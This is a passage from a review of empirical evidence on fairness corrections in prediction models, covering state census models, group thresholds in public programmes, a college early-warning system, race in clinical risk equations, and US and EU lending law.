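Census surveys allow a similar test outside medicine, because residents of every state answer the same questions. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used the 2019 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a separate simple linear model on each state and on Puerto Rico, and tested each model everywhere else. They also trained national models, each leaving out the state it would be tested on. They then repeated both experiments with a fairness method that reweights the training records and adds a penalty for dependence on race.

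Ordinary models trained on one state generally had larger racial gaps in error rates elsewhere than the national model did. The California model was among the better ones, but in the median test outside California, its false positive rates for white and Black people differed by 8.1 percentage points and its false negative rates by 12.8.

The fairness method reduced the gaps outside the training state as well as within the national models, so at least part of the benefit carried over. But the benefit was uneven. With state models, the gap between white people and those who were neither white nor Black stayed larger than the gap between white and Black people, and the fairness method widened the difference between these two gaps. The national model's results were more even across groups, though its gap between white and Black people was still unusually large in six states.

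Sampling error may explain two of the six, because the Montana data include only 20 Black respondents and the South Dakota data about 50. It is a much less likely explanation for Missouri, Indiana and Arkansas, which each have more than 1,500.

Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that developers could predict these failures by measuring how similar two states' data are. States that resembled the country as a whole tended to have smaller gaps under the national model, but the relationship is weak. The two error-rate gaps added up to 35 points for North Carolina, which they identify as the state most similar to all the others, and 30 points for Massachusetts, which they identify as the least similar.

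A small gap between racial groups can be misleading. Only 12% of respondents in Puerto Rico earned more than $50,000, and a model trained there predicted low incomes for nearly everybody in other places. It looked fair because it missed high earners of every race at similar rates.

The experiment combines reweighting with a penalty and does not test any removal method, so it cannot show how much the penalty contributes or how the approaches rank. It does suggest that training on varied data helps fairness carry over, whatever method the developer adds.

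### One method in eight evaluations

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Nithin Narla examined whether a single method works in many fields. He applied group thresholds to models in eight evaluations, two on law school and one each on reoffending, income, consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare use and school performance. He trained new models of two or three types for each evaluation, so he never applied a model trained on one population to another.

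The thresholds were meant to produce demographic parity, and the results seemed to depend on the size of the original gap. The gap shrank in nine of the 14 models that began with one above 20 points, but grew in three of the four that began with one below 5 points. The other three models, all for healthcare, began with gaps in between, which shrank in two of them.

Most of the failures do not hold up, because the study defines the gap as the difference between the most and least favoured groups, however small those groups are. The COMPAS test data include seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Two of the COMPAS models ended with a gap of 71.4 points, or five sevenths, so one different decision about an Asian defendant could have moved it by 14 points. The census test data include groups of five and 25 people.

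A second problem is that Narla chose the thresholds on the models' training records. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, fits its training records almost perfectly. This overfitting makes its scores on those records a poor guide to its scores for new people, even those from the same population.

He reran the analysis without groups of fewer than 30 test records, and separately with thresholds fitted to held-out data. Six models that had appeared to become less fair then became fairer:

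| Model | Parity gap as first measured | Parity gap after the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 points | 38.5 → 18.7 points | Small groups dropped |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 | Small groups dropped |
| Census income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 | Small groups dropped |
| Census income, boosted trees | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 | Small groups dropped |
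| School performance, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 | Held-out thresholds |
| Healthcare use, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 | Held-out thresholds |

All 14 models with large initial gaps therefore improved under one measurement or the other. Five of them used the same law school records, so there were fewer than 14 independent successes. The school result is also fragile because the data cover only 395 pupils. If a fifth of them were held out for testing, the gap depends on about 80 pupils. For logistic regression and boosted trees, thresholds fitted to held-out records reduced the gap by less than thresholds fitted to the training records.

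The gap grew in three of the four models that were already nearly fair, but this is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. One gap grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two, both for farm loans, grew from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 0.9 to 3.1. A gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink, and chance alone can enlarge it.

### Parity by predicting default for 40% of borrowers

The consumer loan results show that a good fairness score can hide a drastic change in decisions. The groups were income quartiles. Before any adjustment, the boosted-tree model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quartile as for the richest, although the poorest actually defaulted only 1.4 times as often. Group thresholds reduced the ratio of predicted defaults to 0.97, close to parity.

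The adjusted model reached this result by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of the people it flagged would have repaid. A lender that followed the model would turn away at least 20 good borrowers in every 100 applicants. It would refuse poor borrowers far more often than before, and richer borrowers too.

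Parity did not require this. Narla's original models flagged a borrower whose estimated chance of default was above 50%, but the adjusted ones chose thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. If a share $\pi$ of borrowers default, flagging someone with a chance $p$ of default improves balanced accuracy when

$$\frac{p}{\pi}>\frac{1-p}{1-\pi},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\pi$$

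With a 20% default rate, the new objective lowers the cutoff from 50% to 20% even without a fairness constraint. This change could account for most of the extra refusals. Narla acknowledges that he did not include a comparison with an unconstrained model that has the same objective, which would settle the question.

The farm loans follow the same pattern. About 5% of borrowers defaulted, and the thresholds raised the share of each type of business that the boosted-tree model flagged from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The largest percentage-point gap between types tripled, so the study counts this as harm. But the ratio of the partnership rate to the corporation rate moved from 0.65 to 1.04, much closer to equal, so by that measure the thresholds helped.

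The switch to balanced accuracy as the objective also makes it impossible to tell from the accuracy figures how much was lost to parity. On the law school records, thresholds cut the parity gap by 96% to 97% for all three types of model, while accuracy fell by 1.0 points for the random forest, 14.8 for logistic regression and 15.9 for boosted trees.

Narla adjusted finished models and set new thresholds in each field, so his results do not show how a constraint enforced during training would perform in those fields, or whether thresholds set for one population would suit another. He simulated a later change by moving each corrected gap 60% of the way back to its original size, and tested an alarm that adds up any excess over 11 points at each check and goes off when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points would set it off at the third check. The alarm went off for all five models that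 had met a 10-point limit and then drifted well past it, but he had chosen the size and direction of the drift himself.

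## Evidence from deployed systems and public agencies

Narla had to simulate how fairness drifts once a model is in use, but public agencies' records contain real drift because each year's cases differ from the last. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used such records to test group thresholds on four problems. They calculated each group's share of the available places from one cohort and applied those shares to the next. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared thresholds with other methods on the same problems.

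### Programmes with a fixed number of places

| Programme | Predicted outcome | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 500 properties | 43% | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
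| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 10,000 students | 25% | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
| Help for school crowdfunding appeals | Appeal not funded within four months | 1,000 appeals | 24% | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three came from work with government agencies. The fourth uses public data from the charity DonorsChoose and an imagined support programme.

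In each case, a model ranks everyone by risk, and the programme selects the people at the top of the list. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected who later had the outcome. They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates across groups. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with the outcome whom the programme selects.

Without a correction, the Kansas models reached white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people. Group thresholds brought the two rates close together in later cohorts. The results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, were more erratic. Precision changed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes, which is five people out of 500 or 100 students out of 10,000. The changes were also not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than their small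 size because some programmes had few cohorts to compare.

The fixed number of places helps to explain why the correction reduced accuracy so little. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and 1,000 people in each of two groups will have the outcome being predicted. If the programme selects the people with the highest scores, it reaches 180 of those 1,000 in group A and 120 in group B. Precision is then 60%, and the true positive rates are 18% and 12%. The lowest-scoring person selected has a 50% risk of the outcome.

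Now the programme moves 60 places from group A to group B. Those who lose a place were just above the cutoff, with an average risk of 52%, and those who gain one were just below it, at 48%. Group A loses about 31 people with the outcome and group B gains about 29, so the programme reaches 149 in each. Precision falls only to 59.5%. In general, if $n$ of $k$ places move, precision changes by

$$\frac{n\,(b-a)}{k}$$

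where $a$ is the share with the outcome among people who lose a place and $b$ the share among those who gain one. Near a common cutoff the two are almost equal.

In the loan pool, where the true positive rates also differed by a factor of 1.5, closing the gap took 450 extra approvals among 2,000 applicants and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. This programme reaches so few people that moving a few dozen places could close the gap. An agency that fills every place also cannot level down, since each place that one group loses goes to the other. But 31 people in group A who would have had the outcome still do not get a place.

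Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. They expect fairness constraints to reduce accuracy more in programmes that reach further down the list, or when a model is much less accurate for one group. In Kansas, though, precision stayed about the same at every programme size they tried.

### Other methods on the same four problems

Lamba and colleagues used the same measures to compare several ways of narrowing the gap.

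| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the attribute | Gap narrowed for crowdfunding and in El Salvador, stayed the same in San Jose and widened slightly in Kansas; precision fell moderately in El Salvador |
| Resampling the training data | Helped with some settings for crowdfunding and in El Salvador, but never closed the gap in Kansas or San Jose |
| Constraint during training | Gap narrowed slightly in three programmes and widened in El Salvador |
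| Choosing the fairest of the ordinary models | Closed the gap for crowdfunding at the price of nearly half the precision; failed in San Jose |
| Group thresholds | Closed the gap in most cases with a negligible loss of precision |

The constraint, which came from Zafar and colleagues, equalised the share of positive cases that the model missed in each group at its ordinary decision boundary, but a programme's cutoff depends on how many places it has. Suppose the boundary is a score of 50%, and 40% of the people with the outcome in each group score above it, which satisfies the constraint. If the places run out at a score of 80%, and 20% of those people in group A but only 10% in group B score that high, the programme still reaches group A at twice the rate. Lamba and colleagues blame this mismatch for the result and say the result does not necessarily apply to other training-time constraints.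 They knew of no constraint designed for a fixed number of places.

They also trained a separate model for each group and combined the results with group thresholds, but this generally worked no better than using group thresholds on a single model. In San Jose, where the data covered only 4,593 properties, the separate models lost considerable precision and reversed the gap between groups. Neither study tested representation removal, so the agencies' records don't show how removal compares with a constraint.

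### A correction that favoured the smaller group

An agency that buys its model from a vendor usually cannot retrain it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a buyer can do by adjusting the model's outputs. It uses the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, Canada, where an early-warning system flags new students at risk of not finishing their programme on time, and advisors then contact them.

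The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's live model, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. On 42,138 test records, the replica flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. They then applied six corrections, separately for age, gender and residency.

| Correction | Predictions changed: age | Gender | Residency | Main result |
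|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating scores for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 | Practically no change |
| Tuning one threshold for everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 | Gaps barely moved |
| Relabelling uncertain cases | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 | Residency gap widened |
| Reversing decisions with high bias scores | 0 | 4,842 | 76 | More struggling men and women missed |
| Correcting decisions with a substitute model | 86 | 0 | 706 | Residency gap widened |
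| Forcing equal prediction rates | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 | About half of all students flagged |

Two of the corrections require specifying which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers' code chose the smallest group for both. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. Relabelling uncertain cases raised the share of domestic students flagged from 24% to 29% and left the share of international students at 8%. The substitute model removed another 706 international students from the list of flagged students, and no domestic ones. The published error rates imply that roughly 580 of those 706 did not finish on time. The correction was meant to help international students, but it made those who were struggling less likely to hear from an advisor.

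These corrections widened the existing gap rather than overcompensating for it. When McConvey and colleagues instead treated the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged, relabelling narrowed the gap from 16 points to 9, but the model missed more struggling domestic students. The substitute-model method changed nothing. As they point out, a low predicted success rate does not prove disadvantage either. Someone who knows the students has to judge which group is disadvantaged, and a buyer who sees only the outputs may not notice that the software already treats one group that way.

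Forcing equal prediction rates failed because the researchers set the target at 50%, so the system flagged half of all students. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have had 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. The original model predicted success for about 82% of students, so a target of 82% for every group would have equalised the rates without adding flags. The result therefore rules out the 50% target but not equal rates in general.

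The bias-score method closed a gap between men and women who went on to succeed by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling students it flagged fell from 44% to 16% among women and from 59% to 27% among men. Anyone tracking only the gap among successful students would have seen an improvement.

The Ontario results are compatible with those from Kansas and the other programmes. Rodolfa and colleagues fixed the number of places and equalised the share of people in need who received a place in each group, which none of the six corrections in Ontario did. McConvey and colleagues warn that their exact error rates may not match those of the vendor's system. That uncertainty affects the misdirected correction less, because the rule about group size produces it whenever the smaller group is already ahead.

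### Cancer risk with and without race

Hospitals have been removing race from risk formulas. This gives researchers a more natural test of unawareness, because they can check the old and new formulas against what happened to patients.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues followed 4,230 patients in southern California after surgery. Cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The table compares a model that leaves out race with one that includes it. Patients count as high-risk if their predicted chance of recurrence is above 5%.

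| Group | AUROC, without → with race | Recurrences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.76 → 0.76 | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69% → 64% |
| Black | 0.79 → 0.76 | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65% → 75% |
| Hispanic | 0.72 → 0.71 | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70% → 76% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.72 → 0.71 | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64% → 82% |
| All | 0.75 → 0.75 | 7.2% → 7.3% | 68% → 70% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved predictions for minority patients and made the model fairer, but their figures are more mixed. Including race barely changed the overall share of missed recurrences. The model missed about ten more among white patients and about ten fewer among the other groups. Each change involves few patients, and the large improvement for Asian and Pacific Islander patients amounts to about five people. The estimated clinical benefit rose for them and for Hispanic patients but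 fell for Black and white patients. Including race clearly improved calibration for Black patients. More complicated models, which let the effect of every risk factor differ by group, had a lower AUROC of 0.73, probably because they overfitted.

Leaving race out of a breast cancer model made it underestimate Black women's risk. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) used data on 931,186 women to test removing race from a model that helps women and doctors decide how often to screen. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.682 to 0.677. But among women screened every year, the number of advanced cancers the new model predicted was 61% of the actual number for Black women and 128% for Asian women. The share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model had classed as intermediate or high risk fell from 75% to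 48%.

AUROC within a group does not detect this error, because raising every Black woman's risk by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, even though it can change who crosses the threshold for extra screening. The original model's perfect calibration score in every group is weaker evidence than it appears, since a regression with a term for each group will match each group's average on the data used to train it. The 39% shortfall without race is more informative.

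### When a risk factor means less in one group

Including race can also help a model account for poor records. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. White participants who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. For Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so their reported family history had almost no predictive value. Black participants were less likely to know their family history and less likely to report one, although they had more cancer.

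The researchers allowed the model's weight on family history to differ by race. AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. Decisions changed more, with the Black share of the half of participants at highest predicted risk rising from 66% to 74%.

Missing family histories cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose one person in ten has an affected relative, which raises their risk from 1% to 2%, and half of these people do not know it. Those who report a family history still have a 2% risk, compared with about 1.05% for everyone else, so it remains a strong predictor. For the two groups to have the same risk, some of the reported histories must also be wrong, or something else must offset the added risk. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute. The model is better calibrated whichever explanation is right.

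### Predicting a doctor's decision

The case for including race is weaker when the outcome is a human decision. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston. Adding race left accuracy at 76.8% and raised AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.839. But it lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for white patients.

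Doctors in these records admitted 43% of white patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. These decisions alone cannot show whether the gap reflects unequal treatment, which a model given race would learn to repeat, or differences in illness that the triage records do not capture. Cancer recurrence is also recorded imperfectly, but it is a medical outcome rather than a doctor's decision.

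### Kidney and lung equations

The best-known example of removing race from a formula is the estimate of kidney function, which doctors calculate from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an estimate of 55 to 64, above the usual cutoff of 60 for reduced function. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) reports that including race led doctors to overestimate kidney function in Black patients and delayed their care, including referrals for transplants. An equation without race replaced the 2009 equation in 2021.

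The new equation was more accurate overall in British patients but still biased for some groups. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* (2026) compared both equations' estimates with directly measured kidney function. The share of estimates within 30% of the true value rose from 69% with the old equation to 73% with the new one, but the new one underestimated function by 7.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 7.5 units in South Asian patients.

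Which error does more harm depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can lead to earlier specialist care, but it can also lead doctors to withhold a drug that the kidneys clear. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in early cancer trials. Dropping the race term from the 2009 equation increased the number who would face a dose adjustment or exclusion by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) found a minimal effect for diabetes drugs. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) reports that, in a multiethnic European cohort, the two equations agreed on who had kidney disease in about 99% of cases, although diagnoses rose among people of African descent.

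Lung function equations raise a different issue because they define what counts as normal. A race-specific equation compares a Black patient with healthy Black people, whose measured lung function is lower on average. If poverty or pollution caused part of that difference, the equation treats the damage as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) notes that low lung function has similar implications for mortality regardless of race, and that race-specific equations can hide emphysema in Black patients. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in 2023.

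Removing race from the equations used to interpret lung function tests seems to have caused little loss of accuracy. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) cites growing evidence that the race-neutral equations predict breathlessness, walking distance and death at least as well as the race-specific ones. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) describes a study of nearly 370,000 people in which both types predicted death about equally well, though the race-neutral equations produced more false positives among Black people.

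Developers can sometimes replace race with more specific predictors. A calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean once gave Black and Hispanic women a 15% to 18% lower chance than white women. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), a 2021 version that replaced race with chronic hypertension and other clinical factors performs equally well. Other predictors do not always capture the whole difference between groups. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) kept race in its model and estimated that removing it would understate Black patients' risk by about 3 percentage points. The rate of cardiovascular events was 15 points higher among Black patients than white patients, so the other predictors already accounted for most of the gap.

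Dropping race usually changed overall accuracy very little but shifted the estimates for particular groups, as it did in the lending audit by Coots and colleagues. An underestimate hurts people when a high score brings them help, as in cancer screening, but not when a high score takes something away from them.

### No trials of the alternatives

Almost all of this evidence comes from testing models on old records. A field trial in 2017 confirmed that the San Jose model could predict violations but did not test the group thresholds. Austria's jobseeker model, which Höltgen and Oliver tried to reconstruct, had not gone into use. None of the studies assigned some cases to an aware model and others to an unaware or constrained one, then followed the people affected.

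Old records cannot replace such a trial, partly because earlier decisions shaped them. The Ontario college had run support programmes for years without recording who took part, so if an advisor helped a flagged student to finish, the records make the warning look like a mistake. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal help. Lamba and colleagues point out that a caseworker may override a fair recommendation, and that after-school tutoring is of little use to a student who works in the afternoon.

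### What lenders may do with sensitive attributes

US law bars creditors from using some of the methods that performed best. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. An ordinary credit model therefore cannot take race or sex as an input or set a different threshold for each group. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, however, if age does not count against older applicants.

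In 2026, federal agencies changed how the rules around that ban treat disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims, in line with other agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed in November 2025 to drop disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act. It also proposed to narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special purpose credit programmes, which lenders create for disadvantaged groups.

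The bureau then eliminated or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a second lawsuit seeking to overturn them, which appears to be the same case.

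Special purpose programmes are the closest thing in US lending to an openly group-based correction. The Act permits them, but regulators have withdrawn much of their encouragement. *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that the bureau had rescinded its guidance on them. The bureau said it wanted to remove potentially confusing language before the rules changed (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). In August, seven agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

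US lenders can therefore safely leave the attribute out, and they face less federal pressure to do more. It is legally unsettled whether a model may use race during training but not when making decisions, as the disagreement between Lipton and Lohaus and their colleagues showed. This uncertainty applies both to fairness constraints and to removing sensitive information from a model's representations. Lenders must report applicants' race and sex for mortgages, but for other loans they would usually also have to estimate the attribute.

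European Union law distinguishes more clearly between correcting a model and using it. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lenders may not use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to assess whether someone can repay. Sex and age are not special categories, although equal-treatment law restricts the use of sex. The AI Act of 2024 classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data would not be adequate and that they protect the data and delete it afterwards.

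A European developer may therefore be legally allowed to use ethnicity to apply a fairness constraint or to remove ethnic information from a model's representations, but a lender could not use it to set thresholds for individual applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and delaying the high-risk rules, so developers need to check which version is in force.

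US courts allow a government to classify people by race only when doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so racial thresholds like those tested in Kansas are legally risky. The other three programmes set their thresholds by neighbourhood income, school poverty and age relative to grade, which avoids that problem.
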